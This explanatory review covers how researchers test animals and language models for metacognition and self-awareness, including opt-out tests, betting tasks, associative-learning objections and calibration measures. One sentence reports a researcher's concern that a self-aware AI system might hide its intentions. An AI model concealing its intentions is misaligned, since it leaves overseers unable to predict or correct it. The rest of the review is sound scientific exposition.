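# Testing animals and language models for metacognition and self-awareness

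## What are metacognition and self-awareness, and why look for them in animals and machines?

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes, such as memory or perception, and using the result to control behaviour. Students do both when they notice that they have not understood a chapter and reread it. Psychologists first studied metacognition in people, who can describe their doubts. Since the 1990s they have also devised tests for animals, which cannot do so, and researchers now give versions of those tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In related work, researchers look for self-awareness, the awareness of oneself as distinct from others, most famously by putting an animal in front of a mirror.

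*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua, who had to sort tones into high and low and could decline a trial when the tone was too hard to classify. In a game that Ackerman (2025) devised for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a language model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate. Both the dolphin and the model can avoid an attempt that would probably fail, which raises the question of whether they use the same ability to do so.

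Declining a difficult trial is not enough to show metacognition. A dolphin might decline trials with tones in a certain range because it has learned that they rarely earn a reward. A model might decline long questions full of symbols because people tend to find such questions hard. Either subject would then be responding to a feature of the task. This is a first-order explanation, meaning one that accounts for the behaviour without requiring the subject to monitor or represent its own mental states. To count as metacognition, the decision to decline must depend on some signal of how the subject's own handling of the trial is going.

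If both decisions do depend on such a signal, the dolphin and the model share an ability in roughly the way birds and insects share flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses wings to illustrate how different structures can serve the same function. A bird's wing is a modified forelimb and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton, yet both produce lift. A shared function doesn't show whether the dolphin and the model have anything else in common, such as a feeling of doubt or the thought "I am unsure".

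### Monitoring and control

The standard framework comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object level remembers or perceives, and the meta level holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, through which the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing.

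Nelson and Narens deliberately gave the object level no model of the meta level, so the relationship is asymmetric. They do not count two department heads who tell each other about their departments as a meta level and an object level, because neither is above the other. They also describe a mechanism that monitors the object level without controlling it.

Nelson and Narens illustrate the full loop with a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well each item must be learned, judges how well they know it now, and keeps studying until they judge that they have reached the target. The student acts on this judgement even if it is badly wrong. Because such judgements can be wrong, Nelson and Narens treat what people say about their own minds as data to be explained, much as an optician might study a telescope to find out where it distorts.

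Such reports are the main evidence about monitoring in people. Animals don't give them, so a researcher can observe only control, such as when an animal declines a trial or takes a second look, and has to infer the monitoring behind it.

In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. They noted that many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it. This is looser than the psychological sense, because a model can improve on a draft simply by having it as input, even if someone else wrote it.

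### Procedural and declarative metacognition

Monitoring comes in two forms, and most of the arguments about animals depend on the difference. Procedural metacognition is acting on a feeling or signal of uncertainty. Declarative metacognition is representing to oneself that one is uncertain, which requires a concept of uncertainty and of oneself as the one who is uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), a review, ties the declarative form to mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The procedural form can rely on something like a rule of thumb, which an animal can follow without representing it. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* (2021) gives the example of looking for more information if something does not come to mind easily.

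Suppose you can't recall a name but feel close to it, so you keep searching. Procedural metacognition requires only that feeling. Thinking "I am hopeless with names, I had better look it up" is declarative metacognition. According to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, procedural feelings arise from how the processing goes, such as how fluently an answer arrives, and hardly at all from what the answer is about. They can mislead because a hasty answer may arrive fluently and be wrong. Declarative judgements can also be wrong because they draw on beliefs about one's abilities, including beliefs picked up from other people, such as the stereotype that men are better at mathematics.

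Some philosophers deny that the procedural form is metacognition. On their view, which the Open Encyclopedia entry associates with Peter Carruthers, uncertainty is metacognitive only if the subject explicitly judges that it is uncertain. One argument for this view is that a looser standard would include keeping one's balance, which also involves monitoring and correction but which nobody wants to call metacognition. Defenders of the procedural form reply that metacognition is the monitoring of activities that aim at information, such as remembering or categorising. Proust (2019) also objects that defining metacognition as second-order closes a research question by stipulation. That seems right, at least as a working policy, so "metacognition" here covers both forms, and the claim that a subject has the declarative form needs separate evidence.

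The distinction is harder to apply to language models than to animals. An animal that declines a trial cannot say that it is unsure, so it is an open question whether anything declarative underlies its choice. A language model has learned the phrases people use to express doubt from human writing, so it may produce "I'm not certain about this" whether or not any signal of uncertainty guides its behavior.

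### Self-recognition, self-awareness and consciousness

Self-awareness also has several forms. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, follow the philosopher David DeGrazia in separating bodily, social and introspective self-awareness. The bodily form begins with distinguishing sensations caused by one's own movements from those caused by the outside world, and extends to recognising one's body as a distinct object. The social form concerns other subjects and what they see or believe. The introspective form is awareness of one's own mental states, which overlaps with declarative metacognition.

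Self-recognition is narrower and means treating an image, trace or product of oneself as one's own. An animal may do this with a reflection or a scent, and a language model might do it with a passage it wrote earlier. Recognising one's body in a mirror does not by itself involve awareness of one's own beliefs or doubts, and a subject with no body might conceivably have that awareness.

Phenomenal consciousness is the capacity for experience of any kind, such as seeing blue or being in pain. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something that it is like" to have such experiences. This capacity, which Browning and Veit call "sentience", is distinct from metacognition and self-awareness. An animal could, for example, feel pain without having any conception of itself. Browning and Veit point out that people often cite mirror tests as evidence of consciousness because, in everyday speech, they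 use that word for reflection on oneself.

It is less clear whether a creature could be self-aware without being conscious. Browning and Veit define self-awareness as the experience of a self, which makes every self-aware creature conscious by definition. Ackerman distinguishes self-awareness from consciousness, while granting that they occur together in humans. Tests on machines can use only a definition that leaves out experience. Otherwise, no one could find self-awareness in a language model without first settling whether the model has experiences.

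| Capacity | What the subject would have | Tests that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural metacognition | A signal of its own uncertainty that guides what it does | Opt-out tests, in which the subject may decline a trial for a smaller or safer reward; the teammate game |
| Bodily self-recognition | Its own body, image or scent treated as its own | The mark test, in which an animal carries a mark it can see only by reflection; versions that use smell |
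| Awareness of its own mental states | A representation of its beliefs, feelings or doubts as its own | Spoken or written reports, in humans and language models; no undisputed test in animals |
| Phenomenal consciousness | Experience | None of these directly |

Researchers who run these tests often distinguish what they measure from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) states that its results might count as evidence for access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but that they have no direct bearing on phenomenal consciousness.

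### Subjects that cannot be asked

Comparative cognition is the study of cognition across species. Researchers infer the mechanism behind a behaviour by ruling out other explanations. For instance, crows that drop nuts onto roads may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may be following a habit from before cars existed of dropping nuts from a height. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a first step, which is to check whether crows drop more nuts when a car is coming, while holding constant factors such as the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. Englund and Beran explain in *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take* that researchers have to work this way because they can't ask a monkey what prompted its response. They add that even an answer would not settle much, since people sometimes make up reasons for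 what they did.

A language model can answer questions about itself at length, but Ackerman argues for setting those answers aside. The model has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, including people's descriptions of their inner lives, and can produce convincing introspection for almost any prompt. Experimenters do better to watch what the model does when something depends on its choice, as they do with monkeys. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend the methods of comparative cognition for AI more broadly, to avoid both overstating and understating what the systems can do.

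### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training runs the model on a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

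The system writes by picking one token from the distribution, adding it to the sequence and repeating the computation. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the system always picks the most probable token.

Token probabilities give researchers a measure of a language model's confidence that has no close counterpart in a dolphin. If a model answering a multiple-choice question puts 70% on A, 20% on B and 5% each on C and D, it is less confident in A than if it had put 97% there. However, as Ackerman points out, these probabilities come out of the model's last layer, so the model has no direct access to them while it is selecting a token. If a model acts on its uncertainty, some earlier stage of the computation must carry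 a related signal.

Those earlier stages consist of internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Researchers who have the model's weights can record these activations and also change them during the computation. Researchers who study animal behaviour rarely have this kind of access.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far and its own output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so anything a model learns during a test comes from the context window. In the teammate game, the context window contains the record of the teammate's earlier answers.

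Finally, post-training turns a predictor that just continues whatever text it receives into an assistant with a characteristic manner, partly by rewarding responses that people rate highly. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because people prefer answers without it and training is based on those preferences.

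### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it to state how confident it is, and the two results can differ. Either kind of confidence can be assessed for calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. A well-calibrated subject is right on three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a subject's correct answers from its errors, regardless of its general willingness to answer. Steyvers and Peters describe a common measure of sensitivity, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

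A subject can score perfectly on calibration and badly on sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. The first reports 75% confidence on every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no sensitivity because its reports don't show which 25 answers are wrong. The second reports 99% confidence on each correct answer and 90% on each error. It is wildly overconfident, since every answer it marks at 90% is wrong, but its sensitivity is perfect because anyone who knew this pattern could pick out all 25 errors.

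Opt-out tests mostly measure sensitivity. An animal that declines a trial doesn't report its confidence as a percentage, but an experimenter can still check whether it declines the trials it would otherwise have failed.

### Why the answers matter

Comparative psychologists want to know where human reflection came from. Subias and colleagues hope that tests on primates will show whether species inherited metacognition from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Developmental psychologists have also used the wordless tests with infants, who cannot describe their doubts either. Smith and colleagues hoped, more boldly, that the dolphin work might help scientists study animal consciousness.

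People who use language models have a more practical reason to care about metacognition. Someone who takes advice from a model has to decide when to check it, and the model's reported confidence helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. In a clinical example from Liu and colleagues, a system that faces conflicting evidence or lacks part of a patient's history should say that it does not know and send the case to a clinician. Whether the model feels anything doesn't matter for this purpose. Ackerman also raises the safety concern that a self-aware system might be better at hiding its intentions and harder to predict.

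The most contentious reason to look for them is moral status. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project went to court in New York to free Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, arguing that she is autonomous and cognitively complex enough to count as a legal person. Happy was also the first elephant to pass the mark test, as Browning and Veit mention. The court ruled against her five to two, holding that the remedy sought for her applies only to human beings. Browning and Veit think that testing for self-awareness is the wrong way to decide whether an animal's suffering matters. In their view sentience is enough, so an animal's pain counts even if the animal can't reflect on it.

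People now ask the same question about machines. Ackerman cites surveys in which 20 to 30% of respondents believed that language models are already sentient. If Browning and Veit are right about what grounds moral status, a model would not gain it just by scoring well in the teammate game. The score could still be relevant, because some philosophers hold that a creature is conscious only if it is aware of its own mental states. On that view, a lack of such awareness would be evidence that a model has no experience, and finding it would remove one reason to doubt that it does.

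## How can an animal show without words that it is unsure?

In an opt-out test, an animal can either attempt a task that varies in difficulty or decline it. A right answer earns a good reward and a wrong answer earns nothing. Declining earns a guaranteed reward that is smaller, less tasty or slower to arrive.

### The dolphin's third paddle

J. David Smith, Jonathan Schull and colleagues published one of the first such tests in 1995, with the dolphin Natua. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes the procedure. Natua heard a tone and chose a paddle. The left paddle was correct for a 2100 Hz tone, and the right paddle was correct for any lower tone, down to 1200 Hz. A 1200 Hz tone is easy to classify, but a 2099 Hz tone is nearly impossible because it is only about 0.05 per cent lower than the 2100 Hz tone.

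A third paddle sat between the other two. When Natua pressed it, the trial ended and an easy low tone followed. He always classified that tone correctly, so declining still led to food one step later. He pressed the third paddle mainly when the tone was close to 2100 Hz, where the two categories meet. On those trials he also slowed down, wavered between paddles, and sometimes swam up with his mouth open, sweeping his head from side to side.

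The dolphin's head-sweeping looks a lot like doubt and may be doubt, but an animal with equally strong urges to press two paddles would also waver, whether or not it registered the conflict. His use of the third paddle to decline trials has a more basic weakness as evidence, because difficulty varies with pitch in this test. A dolphin that responded only to pitch would decline the same trials as one that responded to its own uncertainty.

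### Declining a memory test before seeing it

In a memory test, the same picture can be easy to remember on one trial and hard on the next, so its appearance is a weaker guide to difficulty. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) describes an early example, a 1998 experiment by Smith and other colleagues with rhesus macaques. The monkeys saw a list of pictures one at a time and then had to judge whether a test picture had been on the list. Monkeys usually do worst on pictures from the middle of such a list, and these monkeys declined most often when the test picture had come from the middle, even though nothing in the picture itself showed its position.

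Those monkeys saw the test picture before they decided, so their reaction to it could have guided them. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) made macaques decide before they saw the test. A monkey studied an image on a touchscreen, and the image then disappeared for a delay. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey next chose between two icons. One led to the test, in which the monkey had to pick the studied image out of four and earned a peanut if it was right. The other led to a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On the remaining third, the monkey had to take the test.

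These forced trials measure the monkey's accuracy when it cannot decline the test. Suppose it remembers the image on 60 trials in 100 and has forgotten it on the other 40. If it has to take every test, it gets the 60 right and guesses on the rest. A quarter of those guesses are right by luck, so its accuracy is 70%. If it declines exactly the 40 trials on which it has forgotten, its accuracy on the tests it takes is 100%. If it declines 40 trials at random, its accuracy stays at about 70%. The relevant measure is therefore how much more accurate the monkey is on tests it chooses to take than on forced ones, because merely liking the safe reward will not produce a difference.

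Hampton's two monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. But they might have learned to decline tests after a noise or a bout of grooming during the delay, because such interruptions can disturb memory. To check this, Hampton occasionally showed no image, so the monkey had nothing to remember even if the delay was uninterrupted. The monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones. They also rarely declined after short delays and declined more often after long ones. One monkey met all of Hampton's criteria and the other met all but one.

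The trials without an image are better evidence than the long delays. A monkey can notice a long wait and, as Eaton and colleagues point out, could have learned that declining brings better rewards after one, without consulting its memory. A monkey can also notice a missing image, but Foote (2010) reports in *Play It Again* that the monkeys declined such trials more often from the first session, when they had had little time to learn how declining was rewarded. The oddness of these trials may still have put them off for some other reason.

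### What an animal can learn without monitoring itself

An animal may decline a trial only because it has learned that such stimuli bring little reward. This associative objection became harder to dismiss in 2008, when Smith, who had tested Natua, built a simulation of it with Beran, Couchman and Coutinho. As Foote describes the model, training on a clear example of each category creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at that example and weakens exponentially as stimuli become less like it. Rewarding the decline response gives it a low strength that is the same for every stimulus. On each trial, the model makes whichever response is strongest.

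In a small version, the stimuli run from 1 to 9, with training examples at the two ends. At stimulus *x*, the strength of "low" is exp(−(*x* − 1)/2), the strength of "high" is exp(−(9 − *x*)/2), and the strength of declining is always 0.25.

| Stimulus | Strength of "low" | Strength of "high" | Strength of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | Low |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.25 | Low |
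| 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Low |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Decline |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Decline |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Decline |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.25 | High |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.25 | High |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 | High |

The model declines at 4, 5 and 6, the stimuli nearest the boundary, even though no part of it monitors anything. A stronger decline response widens this range. At a strength of 0.4, the model also declines at 3 and 7. Below about 0.135, where the two curves cross, it never declines.

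The model can also produce the gap between chosen and forced accuracy. Suppose perceptual noise makes stimulus 4, which is low, register as 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. On a forced trial, the model is right when the stimulus registers as 2, 3 or 4, wrong when it registers as 6, and right half the time when it registers as 5, where "low" and "high" tie. Its accuracy is 70%. When it can decline, it answers only if the stimulus registers as 2 or 3, so its accuracy rises to 100%. These are the same figures as for the imaginary monkey that knew exactly when it had forgotten.

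Other researchers reached a similar result from different starting points. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) proposed a model in which the animal learns how much reward each response tends to bring for a stimulus as it perceives it, and picks the response that brings the most. Le Pelley (2012) used simple reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen a response and their absence weakens it. These models show that declining hard trials is too weak a test of metacognition when the animal can learn which stimuli lead to reward, even if the animal is also more accurate on trials it chooses to take. None of them shows that Natua or the macaques lacked metacognition.

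### Taking the cues away

Foote reports that Smith and his co-authors blamed two common practices in particular. Experimenters rewarded the decline response directly, which made the animal more likely to decline whether or not it was unsure. They also told the animal after every trial whether it had been right, which let it associate each stimulus and response with an outcome.

Deferred feedback removes the second of these. The animal completes several trials before receiving all its rewards and penalty timeouts together, so it can't easily tell which answer earned which result. Subias and colleagues list two macaque studies from Smith's group that used this method. If an animal still declines the hardest trials, trial-by-trial learning about particular stimuli becomes a poor explanation. The animal still gets some information, though, because a set with many bad guesses ends with fewer rewards.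 Le Pelley argued that reinforcement learning could also explain such results.

Transfer tests change the task, so an animal that has merely learned to decline certain stimuli should no longer know when to decline. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) hid a preferred food in one of four places, made six macaques wait, and let them either search or take a less preferred food for certain. The monkeys did better when they had the option to decline, and they kept using it appropriately in three new conditions, two that weakened their memory and one that strengthened it. This is evidence against the explanation that they had learned a fixed list of stimuli to decline. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that they followed a rule about some cue that the old and new conditions share, which is why transfer between quite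 different tasks is more persuasive. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, says only that monkeys that acquire the skill in one domain can extend it to others "at least weakly".

Making the animal decide before it sees the test, as in Hampton's 2001 study, removes the most obvious cues, because during the delay there are no answer options to look at and no hard stimulus to avoid. It also addresses the concern that an animal declines only because no answer attracts it strongly, which is known as response competition. However, the animal has less information to go on. Hampton's 2019 article cites evidence that monkeys improve their accuracy more when they judge with the test in front of them than when they judge beforehand. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, a later experiment with six macaques, found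 accurate judgements at both points.

The failure of some species is a further argument that association alone is not enough to pass these tests. Pigeons, for example, learn associations readily, but several attempts to find metamemory in them have failed. Sceptics answer that species differ in cognitive style and that experimenters have not tested them all in the same way, which is hard to rule out while the methods vary so much.

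Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain how primates behave in these tests. That seems fair for macaques, because the controls fail in different places and an associative account would need a new cue for each one. They add that people may also use external cues when they judge what they know. A student who expects to forget a list because it is long is using such a cue. If we dismissed an animal's judgement whenever a cue might have helped, we would hold the animal to a standard that people may not meet.

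### When would self-monitoring be worth having?

It isn't obvious why an animal would evolve anything more demanding if it can get by on cues or a fixed habit. To find out, Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, simulated the opt-out test over many generations. Each simulated animal makes 100 choices in its life. Opting out always earns a reward of 1. Opting in earns a larger reward, *R*, if the animal succeeds and nothing if it fails, and its chance of success varies from trial to trial.

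The animals inherit two traits. Metacognition, *M*, runs from 0 to 1, and a higher *M* lets an animal estimate its chance of success on a trial more accurately. The estimate comes from a normal distribution centred on the true chance, with a standard deviation of 1 − *M*. Bias, *B*, runs from −1 to 1 and is a built-in leaning towards or against trying. The animal adds *B* to its estimate, multiplies the sum by *R*, and opts in if the result is more than 1. Its lifetime fitness is everything it earned minus *cM*, where *c* is the cost of metacognition, which Watson set between 5 and 20. Fitter animals leave more offspring, which inherit both traits with small random changes.

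A simplified case shows why variation in difficulty matters. Suppose an animal earns 2 for succeeding at a trial, nothing for failing and 1 for declining to try. The chance of success is 90% on half the trials and 10% on the other half. An animal that always tries averages 1 per trial, the same as one that never tries. An animal that can tell the two kinds of trial apart tries only the easy ones, so it averages 1.8 on those, 1 on the rest and 1.4 overall. Over a lifetime of 100 trials, it earns 140 instead of 100, and the gain of 40 is larger than the highest penalty for having this ability. If the chance of success is 50% on every trial, the ability brings no gain to offset the penalty.

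In Watson's simulations, metacognition evolved when success was highly variable and neither option was clearly better on average. It evolved even more strongly when the task was usually hard but the reward was large, because an animal that always declined would miss the times when a large reward was easy to get. Watson's speculative example is an omnivore that can eat easily found plants or spend energy hunting elusive prey. When difficulty barely changed from trial to trial, the simulated animals mostly evolved a bias instead of metacognition.

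The simulation rests on the assumption that the opt-out test can measure metacognition. Watson also notes that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success. An animal that could judge difficulty from the stimulus would gain just as much, so the model shows when a good estimate is valuable but not what the animal bases it on.

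### Rats that could have accepted every test

Payoffs matter in real experiments too, and they are the main problem with the best-known test on rats. In 2007 Foote and Crystal played rats a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. The rat had to press one lever if the noise was short (up to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (4.42 seconds or more). Before the levers appeared, the rat chose to take or decline the test by poking its nose into one of two openings. On a third of trials, only the opening for taking the test was available. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three.

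A critique on the forum LessWrong, posted under the paper's title, *Metacognition in the Rat*, points out a problem with the three-pellet reward for declining. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so it also earns three pellets on average. If it has any knowledge of the answer, it earns more on average by taking the test. In Watson's terms, the reward is twice the safe payoff and the chance of success is never below half, so an animal loses nothing on average by accepting every test. Hampton's macaques had to choose among four images, so a guess earned only a quarter of a peanut on average, and declining made sense if they liked the safe reward more than that.

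Five of Foote and Crystal's eight rats took the test about 98% of the time. The researchers thought these rats had failed to learn what the openings did. According to the critique, they had learned the best policy, and their choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The case for metacognition therefore rests on the other three rats, which declined roughly 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest trials and 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest. On the hardest noises, their accuracy was about 75% when they chose the test and just under 50% when they had to take it.

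That looks like the pattern in the macaques, but the critique explains it by proposing that a rat sorts the noises into three categories. The rat presses one lever for a short noise, presses the other for a long noise, and declines a medium one. When it hears a medium noise on a forced trial, it has no response for it, so it picks a lever at random and is right 50% of the time. The proposal also explains why one rat declined a large share of the easiest trials although it almost always got them right when forced: it sometimes mistook a short noise for a medium one. Metacognition explains this less well, because a rat that knew it could answer correctly would have little reason to decline.

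Foote and Crystal designed a new test to address the associative problem, which Foote's dissertation describes. Instead of declining, a rat could ask to hear the noise again before answering. On some trials, it had to hear the noise again. If a rat asks for a repeat when its grasp of the noise is poor, its grasp will be poor on most of the trials where it asks, but on only some of the trials where the repeat is compulsory. On hard noises, it should therefore be *less* accurate after a repeat it asked for than after a compulsory one. The response-strength model predicts no such difference.

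Seven rats completed the test, and on hard noises their accuracy was about five percentage points lower after the repeats they had chosen, which fits metacognition. But they asked for a repeat on 67% of hard trials and 64% of easy ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rat that knew when it was unsure should have asked much more often on the hard trials. Asking also earned a pellet immediately, so a rat had a reason to ask however sure it was. The dissertation treats the result as evidence of metacognition in rats. Foote and Crystal later published the experiment and, in a passage the critique quotes, called the data mixed and said the data cast doubt on the earlier findings.

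In 2019, Hampton nevertheless described the evidence for rats as comparatively strong, citing the 2007 experiment and a 2017 study by Templer, Lee and Preston. The 2007 experiment provides little support for that assessment.

### Jays and the blue cup

Eurasian jays hide food and have to find it again, so sensing how well they remember a location could be useful to them. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) tested seven jays with a version of the shell game. The experimenter put a bird's favourite food under one of two red cups, then shuffled the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. A blue cup to the side covered the bird's second-favourite food. The bird could lift only one of the three cups. Each bird had 44 trials of each kind.

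Three jays, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, took the safe blue cup on 71 to 75% of hard trials, but on only 7%, 38% and 16% of easy ones. When they chose a red cup after a long shuffle, they found the food at least 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The other four birds took the blue cup on fewer than half of the hard trials, and none of them did reliably better than chance with the red cups. One of them, Godot, found the food on 40% of the hard trials in which he chose a red cup, but he took the blue cup on only 14% of hard trials.

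Loconsole and colleagues argue that the three successful jays were not simply reacting to the number or length of the shuffles, because such birds should have opted out consistently after long shuffles and performed at chance when they did not. But a jay that was good at following the cups would score well above chance on the hard trials it attempted even if it used a crude rule to decide when to play, such as usually taking the blue cup after a lot of movement, or declining after four moves and playing after three.

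Forced trials would have helped to separate these possibilities. If Dolci had scored 83% on hard trials without a blue cup, the same as she did with one, it would mean that her choices about when to play were no better than random. The blue cup was there on every test trial, so this comparison can't be made. The scores are also imprecise, because a bird that opts out of three quarters of 44 trials leaves only about a dozen on which to measure its accuracy.

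The four birds that kept gambling are no easier to interpret. A bird that has lost track of its favourite food can still find it half the time by guessing between the two red cups, so the blue cup is the better choice only if the food under it is worth more than half as much to the bird as the favourite. Godot may not have realised that he had lost track of the food, or he may have realised it and preferred to gamble. Loconsole and colleagues favour explanations of the second kind, including boldness, differences in self-control and the fact that the birds got other food anyway. To test this, experimenters would need to vary the value of the food under the blue cup and see how high it must be before each bird stops gambling.

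## Does acting on uncertainty mean knowing one's own mind?

An animal that is unsure can sensibly decline a trial, look for the information it lacks, or answer and then bet on whether it was right. Tests of the last two responses avoid some of the weaknesses of opt-out tests, but they raise the harder question of whether an animal that responds well to its own ignorance knows anything about its own mind.

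### Looking before choosing

In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published the tubes task. An experimenter hides food in one of two tubes, sometimes in full view of an ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape may then touch one tube, and it gets the food only if it chose correctly. The tubes lie low, with their ends towards the ape, so it can bend down and look inside before it chooses, though nobody trains it to do so.

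Three chimpanzees and three orangutans looked into the tubes more often when a screen had hidden the placing of the food. On those trials they picked the right tube 83% of the time if they had looked and 45% if they had not, against 50% by chance. Children of about two and a half, searching for stickers in three tubes, behaved similarly. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, Rosati and Santos gave each of 120 monkeys a single decision, so none could learn during the test when looking helped. Monkeys that had watched a person hide the food tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to peer in from a central spot where they could check both hiding places.

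A simple rule could produce this pattern: search until you see food, then take it. An ape that watched the baiting has already seen the food and can stop. *Metacognition in dogs* (Belger and Bräuer, 2018) summarises later experiments in which Call tested this rule. He expected apes to check more when more was at stake, as a traveller checks again for a passport but not for a tram ticket. He found that their looking depended on how much effort it took, the value of the food and what they already knew. According to Subias and colleagues, apes skipped many unnecessary looks when looking took more effort, but kept looking when they had not seen the baiting. Apes that could locate food by sound also looked less after the experimenter shook the baited tube and the food rattled. An ape following the rule should have kept searching, because the food was still out of sight.

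Apes also seek information about tools. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (Jordan, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and orangutans had to choose a tool. The apes peeked over a barrier more often when they had not already seen the tools behind it.

Apes do less well when they have to work out where the food must be. An ape that finds one of two tubes empty needs no second look, but in the 2001 experiment the apes chose the other tube unseen on only 27% of such trials. This is weak evidence that they reason poorly, because an extra look takes little effort and people also double-check things they know. In the version with three tubes, chimpanzees that had found two empty skipped the last look 14% of the time, and the children did so 5% of the time.

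### Betting on an answer

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace had macaques bet on answers they had already given. In the memory version, as Eaton and colleagues describe it, a monkey saw six pictures on a touchscreen and then had to find the one familiar picture among nine. It then bet by choosing one of two icons. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys' Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, a high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet earned one token either way. The reward has to come after the bet, according to the University of Rochester's description of a similar game, because otherwise the monkey's decisions might reflect only a link between a response and its reward.

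The stakes give the monkey a reason to tell good answers from bad ones. If *p* is the chance that its answer is right, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) tokens on average, which is more than the one token guaranteed by a low bet only when *p* is above two thirds. A monkey that has forgotten the pictures and guesses among nine is right one time in nine, so it loses about 2.3 tokens per guess on average if it bets high. The rats that could earn as much by guessing as by declining had no such incentive.

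The macaques bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Kornell and colleagues also found that monkeys trained to bet on perceptual judgements carried the skill over to a new task, so they had not just learned which stimuli to bet high on.

In one test, chimpanzees did a memory task on a computer, and a dispenser in another place delivered food for a right answer. A chimpanzee lost the food if it did not get there in time, but setting off after a wrong answer meant a wasted walk. The chimpanzees set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones, before they had any feedback.

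### When no answer attracts the animal

The tubes task could have a simpler explanation, because looking into a tube competes with choosing one. An ape that saw food go into the left tube has a strong urge to reach for it. If it saw nothing, it has no strong urge to reach for either tube, so even a weak tendency to bend down and look can be enough to make it do so. This is response competition, which was already a concern about opt-out tests. On this explanation, the ape looks without registering that it lacks an answer, much as a language model might pass on a question merely because none of its candidate answers is strong.

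As in opt-out tests, researchers can avoid response competition by making the animal decide before the test appears, or by letting it bet after it has answered. Macaques, chimpanzees and even capuchin monkeys have succeeded under such conditions. Orangutans and gorillas have done less well. In two experiments, they could search for two hidden grapes or take one grape for certain. They tended to take the certain grape when they lacked information, but only one animal in each experiment did so when the offer came before the memory test. Response competition could still explain the others' choices.

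Another approach is to change the reward. Better food should strengthen the urge to grab at once, so response competition predicts that animals will look less when the food is better. Call's apes made *more* unnecessary looks for better food, and macaques did not show the predicted drop either. Subias and colleagues caution that apes may enjoy looking at good food, which would hide any drop. Bets that animals place after answering are stronger evidence, because the animal no longer has an answer to choose.

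### The objection from risk and curiosity

Peter Carruthers, who denies that the procedural form is metacognition, does not think that animals are merely trained to respond in these tests. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, endorses the case against associative explanations of the primate results. His complaint is that researchers use one word both for executive control, in which one process steers another, and for metarepresentation, in which one process represents another. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop this into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

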